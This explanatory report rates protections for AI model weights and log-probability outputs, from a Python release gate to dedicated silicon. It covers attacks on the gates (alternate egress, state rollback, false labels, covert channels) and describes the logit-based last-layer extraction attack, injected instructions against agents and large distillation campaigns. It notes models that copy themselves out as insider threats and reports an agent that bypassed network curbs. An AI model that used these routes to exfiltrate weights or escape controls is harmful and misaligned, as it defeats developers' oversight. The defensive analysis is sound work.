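# Assurance tiers for protecting AI model weights and outputs, from software gateways to dedicated silicon

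## What is being protected, and what an assurance tier claims

A company that runs a large AI model on its servers wants to keep some of the information there from leaving. The most valuable item is the model itself, a file of numbers. Next are detailed records of how the model arrives at its answers, which a few customers may see in limited amounts and most may not see at all. To protect both, the company places a check between the model and the outside world. The check can run as ordinary code, in a protected area of a processor, or on a purpose-built chip. All three can apply the same rules and accept the same requests, but they differ in who can bypass them. An assurance tier is a rating of how much confidence a protection deserves, given where it runs and which attackers it withstands.

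### Weights and privileged outputs

A language model is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and the finished numbers are the weights. In a report on weight theft that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

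All of that spending goes into producing the weights file. A thief who copies it doesn't need the training data or the training cluster, only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The copy then works as well as the original, without the developer's usage limits or monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. It helps the defender that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice, and that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

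Privileged outputs reveal more about a model than its ordinary answers do. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 94%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 1%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The ordinary answer is only "Canberra", but log-probabilities, the logarithms of those figures, also reveal how likely the alternatives were. Embeddings (lists of numbers by which the model represents a piece of text) and activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) come from deeper inside the model. All of these outputs help anyone who wants to train a second model to imitate the first, a practice called distillation, because the imitator learns more from each query than it would from the answer alone.

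It is unclear how much more privileged outputs help with distillation than ordinary answers do. In *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) proposes controls on releasing privileged outputs but concedes that most publicly known distillation used only ordinary answers. Das also accepts that each provider decides which outputs are privileged, so a company that offers log-probabilities to every customer has no privileged log-probabilities to protect. A check on privileged outputs blocks distillation from those outputs, but not from ordinary answers.

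Model weights and privileged outputs need different guards. A single copy of the weight file is a total loss, whereas a single leaked log-probability response does almost no harm until thousands or millions of them accumulate. A guard for weights must prevent even one copy from leaving the system by any path. A guard for privileged outputs must also keep a count of responses that nobody can reset.

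### The working vocabulary

Egress is any movement of information out of the protected environment, such as an answer reaching a customer's browser or an engineer copying the weights to a USB stick. The release gate, which Das calls a "Finality Sink", is the component that must approve information before anyone outside can use it. In Das's example, the gate allows a partner company at most 100 log-probability responses.

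Alternate egress happens when the same information leaves by a path the gate does not control. For example, the serving software might write every log-probability into a debugging log that a support engineer can open. Das's list of possible paths also includes memory that the host computer can read, storage, and the direct links between accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that run the model.

State rollback means restoring an earlier copy of stored data so that spent permissions become available again. If the partner has used all 100 responses and someone restores a server snapshot from when the counter read 20, the partner can get 80 more. Firmware rollback means reinstalling an older version of a device's built-in software that has known flaws. An administrator who loads last year's accelerator firmware can exploit a bug that this year's version fixed, and a simple signature check will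 pass because the manufacturer did sign the old version.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates so that neither the machine's operator nor its operating system should be able to read or alter the memory inside. If a developer runs its model in a TEE on a rented server, the server owner's staff should find only encrypted data when they inspect the memory. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential VM. Technologies that provide confidential VMs include Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

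A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the machine loaded, so changing one line of the gate's code changes the measurement. Remote attestation is a signed report of measurements that a distant party uses to check what is running before trusting the machine. A developer might withhold the key that decrypts its weights until the rented server has produced a satisfactory report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists what the distant party checks: that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement matches one the party already trusts, and that the report contains a fresh number the party has just supplied, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

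Attestation identifies the code, but a server running vulnerable code can still produce a genuine report. The measurement covers the code and configuration at launch, which normally leaves out the current value of a counter, so a server on which someone has restored an old counter can also produce a valid report. Firmware rollback is easier to catch through attestation, provided that the report covers the firmware and the checker has removed the old version from its list of accepted versions.

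The last term is the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly and everyone who must act honestly for a security claim to hold. For a gate that runs as an ordinary program, this includes the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines) and every person with an administrator's password. Moving up a tier mostly shortens this list, but it also adds entries. For example, a developer who moves a workload into a TEE relies on the chip maker's design and signing keys instead of the hosting provider's administrators.

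### Four attackers, by access

"Secure" means little until somebody names the attacker. Four will do here, in rising order of how close they get to the machine.

A customer with valid credentials can take more than the agreement allows by sending properly formed requests through the normal interface. Authentication does not prevent this because the customer's identity is real, and attestation does not because the server is running as it should. Das treats this as a difficult case for existing mechanisms, and it is the case that a counting gate fits best.

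The intruder is an outsider who has taken over the serving software, the program that receives requests, runs the model and returns answers. The intruder therefore controls what reaches the gate. If the gate relies on the serving software's labels, the intruder can label log-probabilities as an ordinary answer and send them down the unrestricted route. To prevent this, Das proposes doing the labelling, or at least rechecking it, inside the same protected area as the gate. A misbehaving AI model might start from roughly the same position as this intruder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, classifies models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat.

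Trusted execution environments (TEEs) exist mainly to protect against an attacker with administrator control of the host, through its root account or hypervisor. This attacker can read ordinary memory, restore snapshots, replace drivers and attempt to load old firmware. They may work for the developer or the cloud company, or may have stolen a password.

The physical attacker has access to the machine and can probe the wiring between processor and memory, or remove the hardware. Das acknowledges that an insider with root access or possession of the accelerator can generally bypass a gate in software or firmware. Buying better chips does not solve this problem either. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks.

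The order of these attackers is only approximate. A data-centre technician may have physical access but no password, and an intruder who finds one more flaw gains administrative access. A cloud company has both administrative and physical access, so a developer who distrusts it has to plan for both.

### The five tiers

Each tier puts the release gate in a different place.

1. A software reference sink is a gate in ordinary code that demonstrates the rules, with no hardware behind it.
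2. A hardened gateway is production software at the edge of the service, on a locked-down machine through which requests and answers have to pass.
3. An attested TEE or confidential VM holds the gate and its records in an isolated area, and outsiders can check its measurement.
4. Protected accelerator firmware runs the check on the chip that runs the model. This is nearer to the point where data leaves the device, so a compromised driver or host has fewer chances to go round it.
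5. Dedicated silicon uses purpose-built circuits to keep the count and control the exits.

This ladder is adapted from Das's proposal, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. Das, an independent inventor, dated the current version 6 September 2026, and it expires in March 2027. The IETF has not adopted it. The draft's main text lists four deployment stages, starting from a software gateway, while its appendix lists six steps, starting from the Python demonstration. Das does not use the five-tier grouping given here, which keeps the demonstration separate from the hardened gateway, as the appendix does, but combines the appendix's step for protected memory and device links with dedicated silicon.

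The ladder has no authority as a standard, but it makes one useful distinction, between what a gate offers and what it can withstand. Das gives the example of a function called ReturnLogProbs(), whose implementation could move from a software gateway to silicon without changing its name or replies, so a customer calling it could not see the difference. Das therefore argues that nobody should claim that a software gateway closes alternate egress in hardware merely because it has the same interface as a product that does.

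An assurance tier also doesn't measure whether the rules are right. A silicon gate set to an allowance of 10,000 when the contract says 100 will reliably enforce 10,000. A correct counter in ordinary software may be enough against the customer, who only sends requests. The reason to use a higher tier is to protect against the other three attackers.

### Why a tier is not a security level

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are a different five-step scale, well known in the field. They rate a system by the kind of attacker it can probably withstand. RAND gives a long list of security measures for each level, drawn up partly from interviews with security and AI experts, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

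| Level | Attacker it should withstand | One measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing (the use of TEEs) |
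| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation of stored weights |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The speaker in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and added that none of this is public.

The two scales do not match up, because running the gate in an attested TEE does not by itself bring a developer to SL4. Confidential computing is one of several SL4 requirements, which also include hardware-enforced limits on output rate, an advanced insider-threat programme, vetting of investors and four independent layers of security. RAND states explicitly that spending on defences against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and it lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery and armed break-in. For example, if a research server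 holds a second, less protected copy of the weights, a thief can take that copy without going through the gate.

A tier describes one component on one path, whereas a security level describes everything that stands between an attacker and an asset, including staff and buildings. But a security level does not cover the whole organisation. RAND's follow-up work, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), renamed the 2024 scale "weight SLs" and set up a parallel scale for research know-how, because a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how.

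### What to ask of any release gate

Seven questions separate a strong gate from one that merely has the right interface.

- Does it resist replay, meaning the second use of a permission that someone has already spent? The partner who resends the approval for response number 100 should get nothing.
- Does it resist state rollback? Replay leaves the gate's records alone and hopes that it will not consult them. Rollback changes the records, and a gate that has lost its record of spending a permission may well accept it again.
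- Does it control alternate egress, or does it guard one door of several?
- Does it hold against a hostile administrator?
- Does it hold against someone with physical access?
- Can an outsider verify it? Das points out that a bare statement that alternate egress is under control is worth little unless it rests on evidence about every component that enforces the control, such as firmware, memory access and debugging settings.
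- Is it deployed? A product in service has met real faults and real attackers, while a design on paper can claim any property its designers like.

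## A software reference sink: the 2026 Internet-Draft and its Python code

Das published a software reference sink, the lowest assurance tier, with the Internet-Draft. It is a small Python program built on the principle that "computation is not authority to release": a model may produce sensitive output inside the protected environment without giving anyone outside a right to it. The program is useful mainly for showing exactly what a gate has to do and how much of that ordinary code can do.

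### One release, step by step

Suppose the partner company from the earlier example asks for log-probabilities. The model computes them as usual, and the result then goes through six steps.

1. **Candidate release.** The software turns the result into a proposal to release it. The proposal states the model, the requester, the type of output, the destination, the quantity, the policy that applies and a number that nobody will use again. Nothing has left yet.
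2. **Validation.** The gate compares the proposal with the policy and with its record of what the partner has already received.
3. **Reservation.** The gate takes one unit from the partner's allowance in a single indivisible operation.
4. **Permission.** The gate issues a permission, which Das calls a "release authority", for this proposal only.
5. **Check at the exit.** The Finality Sink checks the permission again at the last point before the data becomes usable outside.
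6. **Release or denial.** If every check succeeds, the data leaves. If any check fails, it stays inside.

Each proposal also carries a security epoch, a number that the operator raises after replacing the model, changing the policy or recovering from a break-in. Raising it cancels all unused permissions from earlier epochs at once, but the operator cannot recall outputs that have already left. Das sets no deadline for a cancellation to take effect, and a long streamed answer could continue under an old permission unless the gate checks the epoch again as each piece leaves.

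The permission in step 4 differs from an ordinary access token. Most tokens work like cinema tickets, in that whoever holds one can use it. Das's permission is good for one release. In outline, the Python program calculates two values:

fingerprint = SHA-256(content, attributes)

tag = HMAC(key, fingerprint, reservation number, model, output type, destination, epoch, scope, quantity)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, so changing one digit of one log-probability changes the fingerprint. HMAC is a hash that also uses a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid tag. If an attacker copies a permission and attaches it to a different result, the fingerprints don't match and the sink refuses the result. The draft's pseudocode is weaker here than the program because it fingerprints only the attributes, which would let an attacker keep the permission and swap the content.

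The check in step 5 is needed because conditions can change between steps 4 and 5. While reviewing the program for weaknesses, Das found that a permission from epoch 7 could still work after the system had moved to epoch 8. The sink now rereads the current epoch just before release.

### The partner's last response

The partner may receive up to 100 log-probability responses and has used 99. When it requests another, the model computes the result, the checks succeed, the recorded count rises from 99 to 100, and the response is sent.

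The partner then asks for response 101. The model may still compute it, wasting some of the provider's computing power, but the allowance is used up. The gate therefore issues no permission, and the partner doesn't receive the response.

Next, the partner resends the permission for response 100. The gate refuses because its record shows that permission as spent. This protection depends on the record being correct, so restoring an old snapshot is a separate and harder problem.

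Two simultaneous requests for the last unit are a more common source of error. Suppose the limit is 100 responses and the record stands at 99 when both requests arrive. A program without a lock can read 99 for both, approve both, and release 101 responses. The Python program keeps its record in SQLite, a small database that comes with Python, and locks the database before reading the number. The second request has to wait until the record has reached 100, so the program refuses it.

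A large service can't easily send every request through one locked database. Das suggests dividing the allowance among servers. For example, four servers might each hold 25 units, and none could use another's. One server may then refuse a request while the others still have units left.

If the power fails after the gate has spent unit 100 but before the partner receives the response, the partner may get two responses for that unit if the gate returns it, or none if the gate keeps it spent. The Python program returns a unit only when it can establish that nothing was sent. This favours the provider's secrecy over the partner's convenience, which seems right for such a gate.

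The draft does not specify what counts as one response, and the size of the leak depends heavily on this. If a response covers 4,000 tokens and gives 20 alternatives for each, it contains 80,000 log-probabilities, and 100 such responses contain 8 million. To limit the leak effectively, a provider has to cap the size of each response as well as the number of responses. It should also give each customer a separate allowance. Otherwise, as Das points out, one customer can deliberately use up another's.

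### A gate prevents, a receipt records

Other Internet-Drafts propose signed records of what an AI system has done. One, by Tsyrulnikov, describes an "attested inference receipt", a signed statement that a particular computation took place on a particular platform. Each receipt includes hashes of the input and output and a sequence number, so an auditor can tell if a receipt is missing.

By then the response has left, and Das stresses that a missing receipt does not stop it from reaching the customer. If the partner took 150 responses from a system with only receipts, the provider could prove it afterwards and perhaps sue, whereas a working gate would have stopped the partner at 100. Gates and receipts work well together because a gate can issue a receipt for each release it allows.

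Das expects readers to object that the proposal is only an ordinary permission check placed next to attestation. The reply is a set of tests that a design must pass to count as more than that:

- No other route lets the information out without the same decision.
- The counter controls releases and does more than log them.
- The exit itself enforces the permission, so an earlier check is not enough.
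- A spent permission cannot come back, whether through replay, through rollback or by attachment to a different output.

These are good tests, but the Python program fails two of them. Its counter controls releases and its exit enforces permissions, but other routes bypass the gate, and restoring an old copy of the database makes used permissions valid again. By Das's own definition, the program is therefore "a policy gate in the ordinary sense", which existing quota systems can already provide, and the features that would make the proposal new have not yet been built.

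### The Python program and its standing

The program uses only Python's standard library, which makes it easy to read and run. Das wants engineers to inspect it, attack it and replace its parts with stronger ones. Das developed it with ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), which helped turn the architecture into code, write the tests and look for weaknesses.

Das ran 14 tests on a fresh copy, and all passed. The cases included a spent allowance, a replayed permission, a changed destination, altered content, a forged tag, an old epoch, a restart and competing requests. The tests ran on a virtual machine with five virtual Intel processors and no GPU or TEE.

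The tests are evidence that the logic does what Das intended in those 14 cases, but weak evidence of anything else. The same AI assistant helped with both the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding could easily appear in both and go unnoticed. Das says the program has had no independent security audit or formal verification. It also signs permissions with a fixed demonstration key. Anyone who learns that key can make valid tags, because HMAC uses the same key to create and check them.

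There is also no measurement of the gate's overhead in a real service. The program's benchmark times only Python and SQLite, and Das warns against drawing any conclusions about production systems from it.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a comparable standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. It keeps weights encrypted until the customer's server proves that it meets agreed conditions. The 91 checks in the public test suite all pass, but they run in ordinary Python on made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Like Das's 14, they confirm the logic but do not test the hardware. OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers, while Das has reported no such run.

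The draft remains one inventor's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. Posting an Internet-Draft requires no support from others, but before adopting one, a working group normally asks on its mailing list whether participants support it. When the group that Das is addressing held such a call for another draft in April 2026, Yuxuan supported that draft in *Call for adoption* and offered to review the text.

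Das also has patent applications on the design. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (Das, 2026), the draft's plain-text edition, lists seven published international applications. The formal disclosure to the IETF, *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), covers the draft's first revision and names a single application, which is about 8,598 pages long and has no granted claims. In the disclosure, Das offers licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, possibly for a fee, but only for claims that an adopted IETF specification makes necessary. The IETF hasn't adopted any specification for this design, so a company that built the gate today couldn't rely on that offer. Publishing the code doesn't grant a patent licence either.

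### Eight properties, and which of them the program has

Das sets out eight properties, R1 to R8, that a complete gate should have. The right-hand column below compares them with Das's description of the Python program.

| | Property in plain words | Does the Python program have it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Computing a result gives nobody the right to release it | Yes, for results that go through the gate |
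| R2 | A permission fits one release or a narrow class of releases | Yes |
| R3 | Restoring old software state does not bring back spent permissions | No |
| R4 | Two requests cannot both spend the last unit | Yes, within one database |
| R5 | A spent permission does not work for a new release | Yes, while the database is intact |
| R6 | The same information cannot leave by a route that avoids the gate | No |
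| R7 | If a check fails, nothing leaves through the gate | Yes |
| R8 | A distant party can get evidence that the gate is active | No |

The program reports its assurance level as SOFTWARE_REFERENCE and sets both "rollback_protection" and "alternate_egress_control" to false. One of the 14 tests checks that it never reports stronger assurance than this.

"False" is correct for rollback because the record is an ordinary file. Das chose database settings that write each change safely to disk, so a crash or restart does not reset the counter. But an administrator can restore an older copy of the file, and the program has no newer record to compare it with.

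"False" is correct for alternate egress because the log-probabilities are already in ordinary memory before the gate decides anything. An administrator can read them there with a debugger, and a programmer can add a second web address that returns them without calling the gate. The gate controls only software that calls it, and improving the gate's own code cannot change that.

R8 fails because the program fills in its own description and no hardware signs it. Anyone running the program could change SOFTWARE_REFERENCE to HARDWARE_PROTECTED in a text editor, and a remote party could not detect the change.

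### What would have to stand behind "true"

A stronger gate would need a way to prove its strength to outsiders. Das proposes 15 claims that could go into an attestation report. Several identify the gate, the model and the policy in force. Others give the current epoch, the type of exit the gate controls and whether permissions are single-use. One is a cryptographic commitment to the usage record, so the gate can attest to the record without revealing how much a customer has used. The last few describe the gate's strength by stating whether the record resists rollback, whether other exits are under control, and what assurance level the gate has. The claim names are only illustrative, and Das has not asked the IETF to register them.

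The draft includes a sample report for an imaginary accelerator. Four of the report's claims, including alternate-egress control, are booleans set to true. This conflicts with Das's warning in the same draft against relying on such bare statements. The conflict may come from the order in which the sections were added. Das's version of 31 August already had a section for the sample report but not the question-and-answer section that now contains the warning.

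The sample also omits one of the 15 proposed claims, "release_control_measurement", which would identify the gate's code. Unless the rest of the attestation report supplied that measurement, the recipient would learn that a gate controls every exit but not what code the gate runs.

A boolean can still be useful, depending on who sets it. In the IETF's attestation architecture, "evidence" is what a machine reports about itself, and an "attestation result" is a verifier's judgement of that evidence. In an attestation result, "true" can stand for a check that someone has made. Das presents the sample claims as evidence, where a bare "true" is worth least because it is only the machine's own report.

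To reach "true" honestly, a verifier would need a complete list of the exits and evidence about each one. Das names the main components, and for a server with several accelerators the list might look like this:

- **Firmware.** The report needs measurements of each accelerator's firmware, which the verifier compares with versions it accepts.
- **Direct memory access (DMA).** Devices use DMA to read and write memory without involving the main processor. The report needs the settings that determine which memory the accelerator can reach, and whether the host can read what it writes there.
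- **Links between accelerators.** The verifier needs to know which device is at the other end of each link, and whether that device is also inside the protected environment.
- **Debugging.** The report needs to establish that debug access is off and that nobody can turn it back on without forcing a new report.
- **Device assignment.** The verifier needs proof that the accelerator is working for this virtual machine and no other.
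- **Logs and storage.** A measurement identifies the serving software, but somebody still has to read that software's code to find out whether it writes log-probabilities to a log.

If the list omits an exit, "true" may be wrong even though every listed item is in order. Completeness is the hard part, because evidence about known exits can't prove that there are no others. Das accepts that attestation only passes on evidence about a protection and cannot create one the machine lacks. A claim that named each exit and pointed to the evidence for it would therefore be much more informative than a boolean and would let the recipient notice an omission.

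### When the label is false

All of this assumes that sensitive outputs go to the gate. An intruder in the serving software can bypass the gate by marking log-probabilities as an ordinary answer, which needs no permission.

Better cryptography doesn't help here, because the permission is tied to the output type stated in the proposal, and in this case there is no proposal or permission. When a proposal does reach the gate, comparing it with the permission shows only that their labels match, and both labels could be false. Das describes tests with changed attributes and forged tags, but none in which the label is wrong from the start.

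Das calls this a real gap. The proposed remedy, labelling or rechecking outputs inside the gate's protected area, should work well against crude mislabelling, since a simple format check could tell a table of log-probabilities from a paragraph of English. An intruder who wrote the same numbers into the text of an answer, or hid them in the choice of words, would be much harder to catch. Das excludes such covert channels from the threats the architecture is meant to stop.

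The remedy also has a drawback that Das does not fully address. He says that ordinary answers can stay on the ordinary route and avoid the overhead of the strong gate. But if the protected area has to confirm that an answer is ordinary, every answer must pass through it. This check can be much lighter than a full reservation and permission, since it doesn't touch the counter, but a fault or slowdown in the protected area would still affect every customer and not just the few with privileged access.

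## A hardened gateway: what software at the boundary can and cannot close

Das's Python program controls only the software that calls it, so a programmer can bypass it by adding code that sends data out without calling it. To prevent this, a hardened gateway runs on a separate machine, blocks any traffic its rules do not allow, and provides the only route out of the network it protects.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind for AI agents and publishes its code. An agent is a language model that can use tools. To read a file or send an email, it writes a request, known as a tool call, which other software carries out. aiAuthZ decides whether each call may go ahead. This differs from counting log-probability responses, but an agent that emails a confidential file to a stranger also causes egress. Neither kind of gateway is much use if the model or agent can bypass it.

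### What hardening adds

aiAuthZ runs on a different machine from the agent, and the agent has no password or key for that machine. The rules, the users' keys and the record of past decisions all stay there. An attacker who takes over the agent can send the gateway any request, but can't edit the rules that the gateway applies to it. Kodathala separates the two because a permission system inside a compromised program is compromised too.

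The rules deny by default, so nobody can use a tool that the rules don't mention. The rules Kodathala ships reserve shell commands, files and email for the system's owner. Their list of permitted web addresses is empty, so an agent with a web tool can't reach any site until an administrator adds one. A list of forbidden addresses would be more convenient for users, but an attacker could get around it by registering a new address.

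The gateway also has to verify who sent each request. Each user message carries an HMAC tag that covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the text, a timestamp and a single-use number. The gateway rejects the message if the tag is wrong, the number has appeared before, or the timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds. Every tool call must quote the latest verified message. If an agent reads a web page containing the sentence "the owner has approved this transfer", it gains no extra permissions, because whoever wrote the page doesn't have the owner's key.

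The 300-second limit also gives some protection against state rollback. If an administrator restored an old copy of the list of used numbers, a captured message would work again, but only until it was five minutes old. An allowance of 100 log-probability responses has no such time limit, so restoring an old copy of that count would give back used responses at any point during the agreement. A configuration mistake can also make ordinary replay possible again. If a service runs several copies of the gateway, they must share one list of used numbers, or a message that one copy has accepted will work again at another.

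Each entry in the gateway's log includes a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain at that point. An intruder who controls the whole database can still rewrite the chain from the beginning, so Kodathala advises operators to send the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. Like a signed receipt, the log provides evidence after an event but cannot prevent it.

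### Three ways of closing a bypass

All of this applies only to tools that go through the gateway. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two existing agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without going through the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies.

The weakest is a configuration check, a small program that reads the settings of common agent programs and reports an error if it finds built-in tools that duplicate those behind the gateway. The check takes little effort to run, and Kodathala recommends repeating it routinely as the software changes. It is good at catching an engineer's oversight but does little to stop an attacker. Because it reads the settings only when it runs, it can miss a tool that someone switches on later. It can also miss a malicious program that opens its own connection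 and appears in no settings file.

A locked network restricts the agent regardless of the agent's settings. The operator puts the agent on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host machine's files. A built-in tool that the operator forgot to disable can still run, but its requests can leave the network only through the gateway. The agent can still do anything the gateway permits. If the rules allow email to a partner company, the agent can put a secret in an email to that company, because the gateway checks the recipient and not the meaning of the text. Calls that are harmless individually can also add up to a harmful result, such as when the agent sends out a long file in small pieces. The network's rules are also software settings, which an administrator can change.

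Kodathala ranks a credential broker as the strongest remedy. Passwords and access keys exist only at the gateway, and the agent refers to them by name. To make a payment, the agent might write "payments key", and the gateway would insert the real key after approving the call. Even if the agent escapes the locked network, it has no key to the payment system. But the gateway now holds every secret, so an attacker who breaks into it gets them all.

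The broker works well for actions that need a password, but it does much less to protect model weights and log-probabilities. These are already in the server's memory, and sending them to a machine that will accept them requires no password. Encrypting the weights and keeping the key at the gateway wouldn't solve this, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The locked network is therefore the more important remedy for the information an AI developer most wants to keep in, even though Kodathala ranks it second.

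Kodathala acknowledges that all three are choices for the operator to make and that the gateway can't guarantee any of them.

### What Kodathala tested

In the largest experiment, Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios and ran each scenario five times at different settings. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous tool call even once. One model refused every attack. The lowest refusal rate among the fully tested models was 38%, and the most expensive model refused only half. The models attempted the dangerous call in 44 of 116 cases, but with the gateway in place, none of those calls reached the tool.

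The zero is less impressive than it looks because the gateway had to refuse. Kodathala told it that the caller was not the owner, and the rules reserve the dangerous tools for the owner. Kodathala concedes this and draws the narrower conclusion, which seems right, that the outcome no longer depends on which model the operator chose.

Another experiment tested how much checking identity helps. Kodathala used nine cases based on incidents that other researchers had recorded with live agents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the content of each call blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner is allowed to use. Kodathala wrote the weaker version to imitate a competing design and didn't run the competitor's code, so the result supports the identity check but doesn't show which product is better.

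The gateway did worse on a set of simulated banking tasks in which attackers had planted instructions. It blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attackers, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so on this test the gateway only made the agents less useful.

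Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to respond. Sending a request to a separate machine adds network time, which is probably longer than the decision time but still very short compared with the model's response time.

Kodathala also ran the gateway on its own virtual machine beside a real agent program, OpenClaw, where it correctly refused a shell command from someone who was not the owner. But none of the published experiments gives an attacker control of the agent's machine to look for a way out of the locked network. The tests are therefore good evidence about the gateway's decisions but hardly any evidence for the claim that no other path out exists.

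### Labels on the data

A gateway that checks only the caller and the destination has little information about the data it sends. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) modifies OpenClaw so that data carries a sensitivity label, such as PUBLIC, INTERNAL or RESTRICTED. A program may not read data above its own level or write data to a place below the data's level. If a developer labelled log-probabilities RESTRICTED and a debugging log INTERNAL, the software would block copying the log-probabilities into the log, even if nobody had written a rule about that log.

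Labels therefore apply denial by default even to exits the operator forgot, although a false label defeats them just as it defeats Das's gate. Metere adds a scanner that searches outgoing text for known patterns such as passwords and card numbers, but accepts that it can't recognise a paraphrased secret.

The history of enclawed also shows how hard it is to find every way data can leave. An early version checked JavaScript's standard function for fetching web pages but not raw network connections, which a malicious extension could open directly. Metere has since closed that gap, and all 356 of the project's tests pass. But the guard still doesn't cover separate programs the software starts, certain compiled add-ons, or memory shared with other programs on the same machine. Metere tells operators of sensitive systems to add network controls in the operating system.

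### Who controls the only way out

Suppose a model server may contact only the gateway, and the partner company has used up its 100 responses. An intruder in the serving software who lacks administrator rights can read the next log-probabilities, but every connection they open leads to the gateway, which blocks the 101st response. This is an improvement on Das's program.

An attacker with administrator control of the host can bypass the gateway by reading the log-probabilities from memory, then changing the network rule or attaching a second network connection. A network administrator working with the intruder can give the server another route by adding one firewall rule, without touching the server. In both cases the gateway still refuses response 101, and its log stays accurate because it covers only the requests that reached the gateway.

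The gateway's administrator is just as dangerous, because they can change the rules or copy the keys. Kodathala treats the gateway's machine as trusted and says a full compromise of it defeats the design. Running the gateway inside a TEE would help protect its keys, but it wouldn't close a second route out of the model server. An operator can reduce the risk by having different teams run the server, the firewall and the gateway, so that fewer people can open a path alone. A separate cap on outgoing volume would limit the loss if someone did.

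In 2026, AI developers disclosed that software network restrictions on their agents had failed. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's disclosure in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

An operator can thus credibly claim that a hardened gateway controls alternate egress by customers and, if the network is configured correctly, by an intruder without administrator rights. The operator can't credibly claim that it controls egress by a hostile administrator. Outsiders can't easily verify even the limited claim, because the evidence consists of settings that the same administrators report.

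### What providers changed after 2024

Providers can sometimes stop a leak by changing what they offer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes one such leak, in which the researchers recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid requests.

The attack relies on simple algebra. In its final step, a language model multiplies a short list of numbers, x, by a large matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

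scores = W × x

OpenAI's Ada model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but x contained only 1,024 numbers. Every list of 50,000 scores was therefore a combination of the same 1,024 columns of W. Someone who collects more than 1,024 such lists can count the independent columns, which reveals the length of x. They can also recover W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI's interface reported log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. But it let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until they had scores for the whole vocabulary. Recovering the last layer of Ada and of a second model, Babbage, cost less than $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the length of x and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000.

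OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The researchers' suggested defences included stopping customers from combining log-probabilities with adjusted scores. The attack recovered one layer rather than a working model, and it needed more than the text of the answers. A provider can withdraw that extra information, or put it behind a release gate, and still have a product to sell.

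### Distillation from ordinary answers

Rivals can train on a model's ordinary answers, which the provider can't withhold because they are the product. Das warns providers not to treat a release gate as evidence that they have dealt with this risk.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, according to *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (The Hacker News, 2026). One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced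 it.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), in The Straits Times, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from over 3,500 accounts, with a peak of nearly three million a day. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, also gave a figure for DeepSeek of more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days in July.

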